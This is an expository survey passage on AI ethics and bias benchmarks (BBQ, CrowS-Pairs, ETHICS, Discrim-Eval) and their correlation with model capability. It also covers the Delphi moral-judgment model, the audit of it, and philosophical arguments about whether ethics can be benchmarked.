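*BBQ* (2021) has 58,492 multiple-choice examples, built from templates that each draw on a documented stereotype. In the ambiguous version, the text leaves out the information needed for an answer. It might mention a pensioner and a student who both bought laptops, then ask who needed help setting one up. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. The disambiguated version supplies the missing fact, and the correct answer is then one of the two people. For ambiguous questions, BBQ's bias score is

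$$s = (1 - \text{accuracy}) \left( \frac{2 n_b}{n} - 1 \right)$$

where *n* is the number of answers that name a person and *n*<sub>b</sub> the number of those that fit the stereotype. If a model answers "unknown" to 80 questions out of 100, follows the stereotype in 15 and goes against it in 5, its score is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

*CrowS-Pairs* (2020) consists of 1,508 pairs of sentences written by American crowd workers. In each pair, one sentence is about a historically disadvantaged group in the United States, the other is about an advantaged group, and only the words that identify the group differ. The score is how often a model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotypical sentence, which an unbiased model would do half the time.

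Discrim-Eval, from *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), is the closest of these tests to a discrimination audit. The model makes yes-or-no decisions about people who differ in age, gender or race, such as whether to approve them for a loan or an organ transplant.

Winogender tests whether stereotypes about jobs cause a model to misread pronouns. The model has to work out who "she" is in a sentence like "The electrician told the customer that she had finished the wiring", and the test repeats the sentence with different pronouns.

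### The 2024 results

Ren and colleagues ran the analysis separately for the 26 chat models and for 27 base models, which have not had the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

| Benchmark | Correlation, chat models (%) | Correlation, base models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | 82.2 | 70.3 |
| MACHIAVELLI (harm to others) | −49.9 | −48.3 |
| BBQ Ambiguous | −37.3 | 30.8 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 28.5 | −31.6 |
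| Discrim-Eval | 33.2 | 14.1 |
| BBQ Disambiguated | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Winogender | 75.6 | 85.9 |

Scores on the safety researchers' test of moral knowledge correlated with general ability about as strongly as scores on two admission tests correlate with each other. They also had an 81.6% correlation with the amount of computing used to train the chat models. Three common bias tests had low correlations, so a company could not expect to improve its scores on them just by training a larger model.

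This result is awkward for counting machine ethics as part of safety. Ren and colleagues proposed defining AI safety research as work on goals that are empirically separable from general ability. By that standard, the three bias tests were better candidates for safety benchmarks than ETHICS was. Ren and colleagues also treated bias as an area of AI safety, alongside alignment and machine ethics, whereas the 2021 agenda had left fairness research to others.

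BBQ Disambiguated and Winogender are exceptions because both reward a model for finding the right answer in a text. BBQ includes the disambiguated questions as a comparison for the ambiguous ones. Ren and colleagues criticised Google DeepMind for nevertheless reporting them as a safety measure for its Gemma models.

MACHIAVELLI's correlation with general ability was −49.9%, further from zero than that of any of the three bias tests. Ren and colleagues still called it low because only a positive correlation lets a company present greater ability as greater safety. More capable models caused somewhat more harm in the games, although scores varied little between models. A negative correlation can even mean that a test measures almost nothing except ability. The clearest case is WMDP, a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, whose three parts had correlations between −81% and −88%. *How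 Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) similarly points out that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because only GPT-5 can help design a weapon.

### Reasons for a low correlation

A benchmark that gave out random scores would have a capabilities correlation near zero. Ren and colleagues acknowledged that a low figure says nothing about a benchmark's quality. The problem also affects tests that are merely noisy. Psychologists define a test's reliability *R* as the correlation between its scores and those from an equivalent set of questions. Unreliability shrinks a correlation roughly as follows:

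$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_{\text{ability}} \times R_{\text{bias}}}$$

If a bias test has a reliability of 0.25 and a true correlation of 0.8 with a perfectly reliable ability score, the observed correlation will be about 0.4. A bias test's correlation with ability could therefore fall near the "low" range even if the test mostly measures ability.

Some bias tests may be this noisy. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, ran short versions of ten tests on ten frontier models. Only two tests had even moderate reliability (0.57 and 0.56), and Discrim-Eval gave no usable ranking. But each version had only 12 to 40 items, and the models were very similar. The 2024 models ranged from half a billion to 180 billion parameters, which probably made them easier to tell apart.

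The correlations for BBQ Ambiguous and CrowS-Pairs also change sign between base and chat models. Chat training may have changed how these scores relate to ability, or the true correlations may be close to zero and their signs due to chance. *PBBQ* (2025), which introduces a Persian version of BBQ, describes a Japanese version on which larger models tended to be more biased. This gives some support to the negative correlation for chat models on BBQ.

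For Discrim-Eval, Ren and colleagues used the largest gap between any groups. The correlations for individual groups ranged from 34.2%, for non-binary people compared with men, to −43.2%, for younger people compared with 60-year-olds. More capable chat models apparently discriminated more by age, which the single figure of 33.2% does not show.

The sample was also small. If the 26 models were independent, a standard approximation would give a 95% interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.6 for Discrim-Eval and 0.6 to 0.9 for ETHICS. The real uncertainty is greater, because eight of the models were different sizes of Qwen-1.5. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) saw how misleading a small sample can be. They compared scores on a general knowledge test with the rate at which models recognised harmless records of an agent's actions as harmless. The correlation was 0.85 for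 their first nine models but 0.16 for 20.

### What a high correlation leaves open

The figure for ETHICS is more reliable, but the benchmark's parts differ widely. For chat models, the correlation with general ability was 75.0% for utilitarianism, 50.9% for justice and 38.8% for deontology, which would count as low by itself. The combined score has a higher correlation than any part, probably because averaging cancels some of the noise.

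Ren and colleagues concluded from high correlations that if ordinary progress will improve a property anyway, safety researchers should work on something else. Their argument is about priorities, and moral knowledge may still be worth having. In the Jiminy Cricket games, for example, a more accurate moral classifier would have prevented more harm, whether its knowledge came from safety research or from a larger model.

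The correlation is across different models, so it also can't be used to judge a training method tried on one model. If researchers keep the model the same size and change only the method, a higher ETHICS score may reflect real progress on moral judgment. Ren and colleagues accepted that such controls exist but doubted that people would keep to them once a benchmark became popular.

### Larger and newer samples

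In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) returned to the question with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 48 of which they kept for the main analysis. They cited and checked a result from the Center for AI Safety. The team included fairness researchers, among them Chouldechova, who had proved the conflict between the COMPAS fairness criteria.

Part of their analysis looked at individual answers. They assumed that model *m* answers item *i* correctly with probability

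$$P_{mi} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_m - b_i)}}$$

where *θ* is a trait of the model and *b* is the difficulty of the item. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted this formula once with a shared *θ* and once with a separate *θ* for each benchmark. If the benchmarks measure different things, the separate version should predict unseen answers better. For pairs of an ethics test and an ability test, it improved prediction by only 0.012, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average gain for two ability tests was the same. This supports the 2024 finding on moral knowledge, although the ethics category contained only ETHICS and MoralChoice.

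Desai and colleagues' result for bias was less favourable than the one from 2024. Rankings on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe-behaviour tests correlated slightly more strongly with rankings on ability tests than with rankings on tests of other safety concepts, by an average of 0.04 across the four categories. The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because Desai and colleagues ignored the sign of the correlations and used a different set of bias tests, without CrowS-Pairs. Their main findings held for models released before and after October 2024.

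Scores on a moral benchmark do not always correlate strongly with general ability. *MoReBench* (2025), which scores the reasoning that models write out about moral dilemmas, reports correlations between −0.245 and 0.216 with popular general benchmarks. One explanation it offers is that larger models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, in which case the low correlations partly reflect how much a model writes. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* found that some of the poor results on MoReBench depended on the wording and coverage of the benchmark's scoring lists. A moral benchmark can therefore correlate weakly with general ability for reasons that have little to do with morality.

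### Whether bias benchmarks measure bias

Fairness researchers had criticised their field's benchmarks well before 2024. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examined four, including CrowS-Pairs and Winogender, and found that they often lacked a clear statement of what they measured. *What's Not Said Still Hurts* (2025), which promotes its own benchmark, repeats the criticism of CrowS-Pairs and advises caution in interpreting high bias scores on it. The low correlation between CrowS-Pairs scores and general ability is not evidence against this criticism, because badly written sentence pairs could also produce a low correlation.

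A different weakness of BBQ is that its scores may partly reflect reasoning ability. When Desai and colleagues averaged accuracy over its ambiguous and disambiguated questions, the resulting ranking of models was closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. In one of their examples, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The answer "John" may come from a stereotype, or just from a failure to recognize that the text doesn't give enough information to tell.

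They found the opposite problem in a fairness test from the DecodingTrust collection. The model uses details such as race, gender and education to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. It scores well if its predictions satisfy statistical parity, meaning it predicts high earnings at the same rate for each group. A model that has learned more about existing inequality may make more unequal predictions and score worse. Even a perfect predictor would fail, because the share of people earning more than $50,000 differs between groups.

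The design of a bias test can affect models' rankings more than the group it covers does. In the same study, models' rankings on gender and race within one benchmark agreed far more than their rankings on gender in two different benchmarks. Guey and colleagues found that eight of their ten tests detected gender bias in occupations, but the tests ranked the models no more consistently than chance, with agreement of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Models mostly favoured women when tests forced a choice, but still showed traditional stereotypes in free writing and pronoun puzzles. Adding six weaker models made several tests more reliable but did not make their rankings agree, which suggests that these bias tests measure different things.

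BBQ was one of the two tests that detected almost nothing, because frontier models had learned to answer "unknown". Companies still report it when they release new models. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark reported with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one of two reported with Claude Opus 4.6.

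## The Delphi moral-judgment model, its audit and its authors' reply

Delphi is a language model that predicts how people would judge everyday acts. When a user types "helping a friend", it returns "It's good". Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online in October 2021. They used part of ETHICS as training data, though they did not belong to the ML safety group around Hendrycks. Newspapers covered the model widely, and a month after its release another team published a detailed critique.

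### The Commonsense Norm Bank

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained Delphi on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which combines five earlier datasets of crowd workers' judgments:

| Source | What it contains | Entries in the Norm Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | Rules of thumb, such as that running a blender at 5am is rude | 1,449,134 |
| Moral Stories | Short stories with a moral and an immoral version of an action | 144,000 |
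| Scruples | Pairs of acts, with a judgment of which is less ethical | 28,296 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Social media posts, labelled for offence and stereotypes | 28,242 |
| ETHICS | Short commonsense scenarios | 20,948 |

Social Chemistry supplied 87% of the entries and ETHICS about 1%. The ETHICS entries came only from the short commonsense scenarios, not from the parts on justice, deontology, virtue or utilitarianism. Workers wrote Social Chemistry's rules of thumb in response to situations from two Reddit forums, a newspaper advice column and a collection of short stories.

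People made fewer judgments than the total of 1.7 million suggests. Social Chemistry contains 292,000 rules of thumb, and Jiang and colleagues turned them into more than 1.4 million entries by rephrasing statements as questions, adding background details, varying the grammar and reversing verdicts. For instance, they reversed "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" and added "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", which the model had to reject.

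Delphi learned three question formats. In the free-form format, the user describes an act, and the model classifies it as good, bad or a matter of personal discretion and adds a phrase such as "It's rude". In the yes/no format, the user states a moral opinion, such as "we should not pay women and men equally", and the model outputs agreement or disagreement. In the relative format, the model picks the more acceptable of two acts.

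The team started from a version of T5, an 11-billion-parameter Google language model, that some of them had already trained on common-sense questions. They reasoned that moral verdicts often depend on ordinary facts. For example, judging whether it is all right to ask a child to touch a socket with a coin requires knowing what electricity does.

### Reported accuracy

Jiang and colleagues compared Delphi with GPT-3, whose prompt included 30 solved examples. The scores below are percentages on Norm Bank examples held out from Delphi's training. The last column shows the score for always giving the most common label.

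| | Delphi | GPT-3 | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form: good, discretionary or bad | 80.4 | 49.9 | 40.6 |
| Free-form: bad or not bad | 93.5 | 68.9 | 66.1 |
| Free-form: written verdict, rated by people | 91.2 | 83.9 | |
| Yes/no: agree or disagree | 98.0 | 82.2 | 50.0 |
| Yes/no: written verdict, rated by people | 94.3 | 81.6 | |

The headline accuracy of 92.8% is the average of Delphi's two scores for written verdicts. For each format, Mechanical Turk workers judged whether each of 1,000 answers was plausible, with three workers per answer and the majority deciding. This is a lenient standard, since "It's okay" and "It's nice" might both pass. When Delphi had to choose between good, discretionary and bad, it was right 80.4% of the time.

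The paper contrasts Delphi's 92.8% with 60.2% for GPT-3 without any examples. This comparison mixes two measures, because the 92.8% comes from ratings by people and the 60.2% is an average of automatic label scores. With 30 examples, GPT-3 averaged 82.8% on the ratings by people, ten points below Delphi. Delphi had also trained on nearly 1.4 million entries of the same kind as the test. The scores are good evidence that a model can learn to predict crowd workers' verdicts, but they do not show that Delphi had a better grasp of ethics in general.

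The team also wrote 259 situations in which an added detail might change the verdict. For example, Delphi labelled killing a bear "wrong", killing a bear to save a child "okay", and killing a bear to please a child "wrong". Delphi was right on 88.7% of the situations, while GPT-3 was right on at most 75.4%.

### The public demonstration

Visitors to the Delphi website could ask about anything, and by July 2022 they had sent more than four million queries. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, it seemed relatively easy to get answers that were racist, sexist or in favour of genocide, and examples of poor verdicts soon circulated on social media. Some answers appeared to favour the rich. Delphi rated spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children as "reasonable", $15,000 or $15 million as "okay", and $15 billion as "wasteful".

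Other answers were merely inconsistent. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* reports that "becoming a robot" was "bad" but "becoming a cyborg" was "acceptable". Jiang and colleagues published a list of failures themselves:

- Practising drums was "okay" at 12:15pm and "rude" at 12:30pm.
- Torturing a cat "in secret" was "cruel", but doing so "if others don't see it" was "okay".
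- Eating with the left hand in India was "normal", although many people there consider it unclean.
- Performing genocide was "okay" "if it creates jobs".

They thought that harmless details that usually accompany good acts, such as creating jobs, could reverse a verdict. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that the team also admitted the model had difficulty with illegal acts, such as running a red light in a hurry.

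Such examples cannot show how often Delphi failed, because users looked for failures and shared the most striking ones. But even a model with a high test score can give many bad answers on a busy public website. If the reported accuracy had held for the public's queries, 7.2% of four million answers, or about 288,000, would still have been implausible.

Within days, the team added a website disclaimer warning users not to treat the outputs as advice for humans. Soon afterwards, users also had to tick three boxes before asking a question. The team later removed the relative format from the website.

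### Retraining and the human rights test

Jiang and colleagues then used the public's queries to retrain the model, and called the new version Delphi+. They selected 78,131 queries, most of them about gender, race or other identities, and asked at least three workers to correct each answer where necessary. When workers disagreed, the team kept their different answers in the training data.

Delphi's developers measured bias by combining 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 identities to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted every answer that disagreed with a statement as bias. The error rate was 1.3% (about 105 statements) for Delphi and 0.68% (about 55) for Delphi+. Delphi's errors were most common for poor and homeless people and for people from places such as North Korea. Its error rate fell to 0.19% when the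 wording was changed to people *should have* the right, so some of the original errors may have reflected the fact that people are often denied these rights.

Neither version made any errors about gender, although users had gotten sexist answers from the website, so the test missed at least some of the model's bias. A model can answer that women have a right to equal pay and still rate an everyday act more harshly when a woman does it. A better test for this would change only the person in a description, as discrimination audits change only the name on a job application.

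### The audit and the later versions

Talat, Blix and colleagues criticized Delphi in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (November 2021) and broadened their critique in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), which they presented at NAACL, a major conference on language technology. The work they called an audit was a critical reading of Delphi's data, design and claims, with no new tests. They chose Delphi because it was prominent, but they objected to the whole task of predicting moral verdicts from text and considered any model built for it "unsafe at any accuracy".

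Jiang and colleagues added a section on counterarguments when they revised their paper in July 2022. A later version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

One criticism concerned expertise. The original Delphi paper had called it "arbitrary and simplistic" to apply ethical theories to complex real-life situations. Talat and colleagues recommended multidisciplinary teams and quoted the ETHICS paper's warning that computer scientists should not try to reinvent ethics from scratch. The Delphi authors changed course on this point. The philosopher Regina Rini joined them for the 2022 revision, and Sydney Levine, who contributed expertise in moral psychology, had joined by 2025. Both later versions base Delphi's design on the work of the philosopher John Rawls.

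### Non-moral labels and missing context

Some of Delphi's verdicts concern health or religious rules rather than morality. It returned "It's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy and "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee as a Mormon. Talat and colleagues objected that the label "descriptive morality" groups such judgments with moral ones.

Jiang and colleagues reply that they included both moral norms and social conventions because recent moral psychology finds no coherent distinction between them. That is a reasonable defence for table manners, and perhaps for cleaning a toilet with a national flag, another of the audit's examples. It doesn't work for the allergy, which is neither a moral matter nor a convention. The soy milk example still appears among Delphi's "representative predictions" in the 2025 article.

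Delphi has to judge an act from a few words, which can be ambiguous. "Stabbing someone with a cheeseburger" could mean stabbing a person who has a cheeseburger or using the cheeseburger as the weapon. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than in writing. They add that it may be impossible to know in advance which details a moral decision requires.

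Jiang and colleagues partly answer this with 259 situations with added details. They report that an added detail always shifted Delphi's verdict in the same direction as people's, and that the size of the shift also matched in 74.5% of cases. Delphi can therefore use the details it receives, but it still gives a verdict when the user leaves out the decisive one. The authors accept that future systems will need to do more than turn one input into one output.

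### Claims of diversity

The original Delphi paper used the word "diverse" 16 times. Talat and colleagues considered three possible meanings: diverse moral views, diverse workers or diverse examples. They found no evidence about the workers' moral views. Where the source datasets gave details of their workers, most were white and American. All five datasets also relied on Reddit to some degree. The examples were varied in that they came from datasets with different purposes, but Talat and colleagues did not think this was enough to justify the word.

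Jiang and colleagues have conceded most of this. They describe the Norm Bank's judgments as coming "primarily from educated, white crowdworkers in the US" and present Delphi as a model of US participants' views. This answers the complaint about unsupported claims, but the data are as narrow as before. The authors also did not collect demographic information about the workers who rated Delphi's answers.

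### A descriptive model that prescribes

Jiang and colleagues have always described Delphi as a descriptive model, but its answers are worded prescriptively. It returns "It's bad" rather than "people think it's bad". In their audit, Talat and colleagues objected mainly to this, arguing that a system that gives moral verdicts creates and reinforces norms, whatever its designers intend.

Their account of the training helps to show where description ends. They assumed that training reduces a loss of the usual form,

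$$L = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(j_n \mid s_n)$$

where *s*<sub>n</sub> is the text of a situation, *j*<sub>n</sub> is a worker's judgment of it, and *p* is the probability that the model gives to that judgment. Suppose that 60 of 100 workers call an act "rude" and 40 call it "okay" (invented numbers). The loss is lowest when the model gives these answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, which accurately describes the workers' opinions. If the website then displays only "It's rude", the user learns nothing about the 40 who disagreed.

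Delphi is also hard to see as purely descriptive because its authors have used its predictions of what people would say to control other programs. In one experiment, a language model proposed five next sentences for a story, and Delphi's scores determined which one to use. In a separate study, three of Delphi's authors and two other researchers used it to steer agents in text games, much as Hendrycks and colleagues used a classifier trained on ETHICS.

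Jiang and colleagues now state that they do not necessarily endorse the judgments in the Norm Bank and that Delphi is not ready to be an authoritative guide to everyday decisions. They leave theorists and society to debate whether a better system should ever give ethical advice. These limits on Delphi's use are sensible, but they do not change the form of its answers. Reporting the share of workers who gave each verdict would come closer to the description that Jiang and colleagues say they want.

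### Averaging, debate and accountability

Talat and colleagues compare Delphi to a well-known contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was very close, but the ox had a true weight to check it against, and moral questions have no such check. They also note that a prejudice can be the majority view, as hostility to Roma people is in parts of Europe. They call deriving norms from existing judgments "populism without democracy" because it appeals to the majority but lets nobody take part or object.

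In their reply, Jiang and colleagues rely on Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that a philosopher could look for patterns in many people's judgments of many cases. Rawls later added that principles of justice must also correct those judgments. The authors present Delphi as the first half of this method. For the second half, they built an experimental system, Delphi-Hybrid, which combines Delphi's predictions with rules based on ten principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill".

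Delphi-Hybrid splits a description into parts and also paraphrases it. Delphi judges the original, the parts and the paraphrases, and the rules add further judgments. The system then decides which judgments to keep by solving

$$\max \left( \sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{(i,j)} x_{ij} \right), \qquad x_{ij} \le 2 - x_i - x_j$$

Here *x*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the system keeps judgment *i* and 0 if it does not, and *w*<sub>i</sub> is the judgment's weight. The second sum covers pairs of judgments that contradict each other, and *x*<sub>ij</sub> can be 1 only if the system drops at least one of the pair. Delphi's verdicts on the original and its paraphrases have a weight of 3, and all other judgments have a weight of 1. Dropping one of the heavier verdicts therefore raises the total only if it contradicts more than three of the judgments kept. The final answer is the majority view among the judgments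 kept.

For "mass genocide for greater good", the rule against killing and Delphi's verdict on "mass genocide" were both negative, and so was Delphi-Hybrid's final answer. Delphi-Hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on difficult queries from the website but 2.0% less accurate on the Norm Bank.

Delphi-Hybrid shows that the majority's verdict does not have to be final. But the researchers chose the rules and weights themselves, and the people a verdict affects still have no part in the process. The researchers say that choosing Gert's principles was not an endorsement and that other rules would also work. That makes the system flexible but doesn't settle who should choose the rules.

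The 2025 article cites the audit only once, for the view that morality is too individual and personal for machines to learn. Jiang and colleagues respond with evidence that moral systems in different societies have important similarities. This misses the argument in the audit, where Talat and colleagues described ethics as a social and political process in which people must be able to dispute accepted views. Widespread agreement does not answer that objection, since some of the views people most need to dispute are widely held.

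Their final objection is that nobody is accountable for Delphi's verdicts. Crowd workers could in principle answer for their own judgments, but they don't control the new judgments a model derives from them. Talat and colleagues point out that EU data protection law allows people to challenge some automated decisions, but a challenge would be difficult if the moral verdict were hidden inside a larger system.

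Delphi-Hybrid helps a little because it displays the judgments and rules behind an answer, so a critic could challenge one of them. The authors also released their code and made the data available to researchers on request. However, the 2025 article does not say who would be responsible if someone relied on a harmful verdict.

### How far the audit applies to other models

Talat and colleagues remarked that many of their points would also apply to ETHICS. They granted that ETHICS differs by giving a model explicit ethical perspectives, such as deontology or utilitarianism. A reader can at least tell which standard a verdict is supposed to follow. The exception is the commonsense part of ETHICS, which isn't tied to a stated theory. Talat and colleagues wrote in 2022 that this part resembles Delphi's task in concept and aims, and it is also the only part of ETHICS in the Norm Bank.

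Jiang and colleagues further trained Delphi and the model it was built from on 100 examples from each part of ETHICS. Delphi scored 49.6% on deontology, compared with 24.7% for the earlier model, and also did better on every other part. Training on the Norm Bank's everyday verdicts from crowd workers evidently helps a model with questions based on moral theories, which suggests that models can learn some of the same patterns from the Norm Bank and ETHICS.

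Some of the audit's findings are specific to Delphi. Another dataset might have a broader group of workers or fewer labels about health, so researchers would have to check each one. ETHICS leaves out many disputed cases, which reduces contradictions but also removes disagreements that are essential according to the audit. The objections about missing context and single verdicts, however, apply to any model that answers a short description with "right" or "wrong". A system that prompted users for more details or reported disagreement would avoid some of these objections.

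Delphi's approval of genocide that creates jobs is enough to show that a model can be highly accurate on a moral test and still make terrible mistakes. We can't infer from it how often other models make such mistakes, especially much newer ones. The claim "unsafe at any accuracy" rests instead on an argument about debate and responsibility, which no accuracy score could confirm or refute.

Talat and colleagues compared AI safety to seat belts, which protect people without any understanding of ethics, and did not reject it. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins had made a similar point about guards and warning lights. The dispute was not simply between safety and fairness researchers. Maarten Sap, one of Delphi's authors, had led the Social Bias Inference Corpus, which the team included in the Norm Bank specifically to reduce racism and sexism in the model's answers.

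## Arguments that a moral benchmark cannot measure ethics

Some of Talat and colleagues' objections were to how the Delphi team had built its model. Other critics argue that no benchmark, meaning a dataset and a metric that scores a model's performance on it, could measure ethics, whoever writes the questions and labels the answers. Better datasets will not help if these critics are right about scoring itself, but describing the scores more carefully might be enough if they are right only about what people conclude from them.

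### The missing ground truth

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argued that an ethics benchmark is impossible. LaCroix is a philosopher, and Luccioni works at the AI company Hugging Face. A revised version appeared in the journal *AI and Ethics* in 2025. Their main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A benchmark needs a ground truth, meaning correct answers to compare with the model's.
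2. In ethics, the correct answers would have to be moral facts that researchers can know.
3. Philosophers disagree about whether there are any moral facts, so researchers cannot take them for granted.
4. The labels in a moral dataset only record what some group of people said.
5. The score therefore measures agreement with that group's values, not how ethical the model is.

The third step draws on metaethics, the study of what moral claims are. Moral realists think "murder is wrong" is true or false regardless of what anyone believes. Emotivists think it expresses an attitude and so cannot be true or false. Error theorists think people use it to state a fact, but that there are no moral facts. LaCroix and Luccioni do not choose between these views, but they object that people who build ethics benchmarks assume realism without defending it.

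If moral realism is true, the labels might be correct even if nobody can prove it, so this argument does not establish that a benchmark is impossible. LaCroix and Luccioni moved slightly in this direction. In 2022 they called the question of how ethical a model's decisions are "incoherent", and in 2025 they called it "question-begging (at best) and incoherent (at worst)".

They think their second argument works even if there are moral facts. A system in the real world can face endlessly many situations, and no dataset can include all the rare ones. A chess program in an unfamiliar position can only lose a game, but a system whose options include immoral acts can hurt someone. This is a good reason not to trust a high score too much. But it applies to any test of a system that works in an open environment, including tests of driving and medical diagnosis, and those tests still measure something.

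A natural reply to the main argument is that a test can have correct answers even if there are no moral facts. The 2025 article considers a version of this reply, in which a program can learn to tell pictures of unicorns from pictures of horses even though unicorns don't exist. LaCroix and Luccioni answer that the pictures are real and that people agree about what counts as a unicorn. They accept that researchers could test a model's knowledge of social conventions in the same way, but conventions differ between groups and are only a proxy for ethics.

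Scoring is still possible under that answer. A result on ETHICS measures agreement with the English-speaking workers who labelled it. The argument defeats the further claim that a model with a high score *is* ethical. LaCroix and Luccioni worry about companies that would make this claim, such as a carmaker that trains a car on survey answers and advertises it as more ethical than a competitor's. The carmaker would also have a financial interest in the choice of standard, since buyers may prefer a car that always protects its passengers.

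Another reply is that some cases are uncontroversial. Hardly anyone defends kicking a dog for fun, and LaCroix and Luccioni accept that different moral theories often recommend the same action. Agreement makes a model's failure on such cases informative, although it does not prove that the agreed answer is true. If a model approves of genocide, as Delphi sometimes did, people with very different moral theories can agree that something has gone wrong. A perfect score is much less informative, because these cases leave out every question on which those people disagree.

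LaCroix and Luccioni recommend talking about values instead of ethics, because values obviously belong to someone. In their 2022 preprint, they suggest claims of the form "Model M aligns with the set of values, V, in context, C". For ETHICS, a researcher could report that a model agrees with workers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain about short everyday scenarios. This wording would avoid most of the confusion, but it would not determine whose values a model ought to follow, which they recognise as a separate and difficult question.

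### Dilemmas as test questions

In the Moral Machine, an online game from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, people choose what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. The car might hit pedestrians or swerve into a barrier and kill its passengers, and the people at risk differ in age, sex, number and social status. The game had collected nearly 40 million decisions by 2018. Some researchers then compared their own systems' choices with these answers.

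LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, argues that this misunderstands what dilemmas are for. The game descends from the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. Most people would divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but would not push someone off a bridge to stop it, although one person dies and five survive in both cases. Philosophers compare the cases to find out which difference matters. Foot suggested that duties not to harm people usually outweigh duties to help them. Foot was writing about abortion, and the trolley case was useful because readers had fewer fixed opinions about it.

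The conclusion of such a comparison is conditional: *if* you have these intuitions, this principle may explain them. LaCroix's argument against using dilemmas as test questions is then short:

1. A test question needs a right answer.
2. Philosophers design moral dilemmas to have no clear right answer.
3. Marking a model right or wrong on a dilemma is therefore a category mistake.

An anti-realist, who thinks there are no moral facts, could reply that social acceptability is the closest thing to ethics that anyone can measure. LaCroix agrees but considers this beside the point, because researchers often present a fact about public opinion as a fact about ethics. LaCroix would accept a substitute measure if it represented its target well and researchers knew what they were measuring.

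This argument does show that if informed people cannot settle a dilemma, the popular answer should not be scored as correct. But most ETHICS items are not dilemmas, and the disputed cases are in a separate set.

Researchers can also learn from dilemmas without grading the answers. *CORDA* (2026) has 90 dilemmas, including trolley problems, an overcrowded lifeboat and a laboratory emergency in which a model must save either a human or a robot. It aims partly to test whether models apply moral rules consistently across cases with similar structures but different settings, which does not require correct answers. However, *CORDA* also gives the responses a morality score, and any such score depends on a prior view of which responses are better.

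### What majority labels do to a minority

Suppose 60% of a community answers ten moral questions one way and the other 40% answers all ten the opposite way. The questions might all concern what adults owe their parents, so that one general outlook decides every answer. If a dataset labels each question with the majority's answer, a model that reasons exactly as the minority does would score zero.

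An average rate of agreement would not reveal the problem. In this community, the majority agrees with all ten labels and the minority with none, so the average is six. If a different 40% of people lost each vote, everyone would agree with about six labels, and the average would be the same.

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), Noothigattu and colleagues proposed averaging people's preferences instead of counting votes. They used 18 million choices by 1.3 million Moral Machine players to represent each person by a list of weights, such as how much it matters that a victim is young or is crossing legally. Their method averages the lists, and the car picks the option with the higher weighted score.

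Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, worked out what averaging does when a majority A and a minority D have different weights. They assumed that everyone within a group has the same weights. Geometrically, each list of weights is an arrow *θ*, and the angle between two arrows shows how much the groups differ. At 0° they agree about everything, and at 180° they disagree about everything. If the minority is a share *α* of the population, the average arrow *θ*<sub>C</sub> points in the direction of

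$$\alpha\,\theta_D + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_A$$

and, for randomly chosen pairs of options, the minority wins this share of the disputes:

$$\frac{\text{angle between } \theta_C \text{ and } \theta_A}{\text{angle between } \theta_D \text{ and } \theta_A}$$

Take a minority of 40% whose arrow is at 90° to the majority's. The average arrow is then 33.7° from the majority's, so the minority wins 33.7/90, or 37%, of the disputes. If the groups are 150° apart, it wins only 26%. Applied to ten disputed questions, the methods compare as follows:

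| Method | Questions the minority wins, on average |
|---|---|
| Majority vote on each question | 0 |
| Averaged weights, groups 90° apart | 3.7 |
| Averaged weights, groups 150° apart | 2.6 |
| One randomly chosen person decides | 4 |

Averaging serves the minority worst when the groups differ most. It also rewards dishonesty, because the majority can cancel the minority's influence by exaggerating its own preferences. Feffer and colleagues proved that whenever there is a stable outcome, in which neither group would gain by changing its answers, the majority wins every dispute. For a 40% minority, a stable outcome exists only if the groups are less than about 138° apart. This result matters more for a public vote than for a dataset, since crowd workers usually have little reason to manipulate a model.

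Taking the median of each weight stops this kind of manipulation, but then the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Letting a randomly chosen person decide is proportional and gives nobody a reason to lie, but economists have found it unattractive because it leaves so much to chance. Feffer and colleagues concluded that a better formula does not resolve conflicting values, and that people may also need ways to debate and reconcile them.

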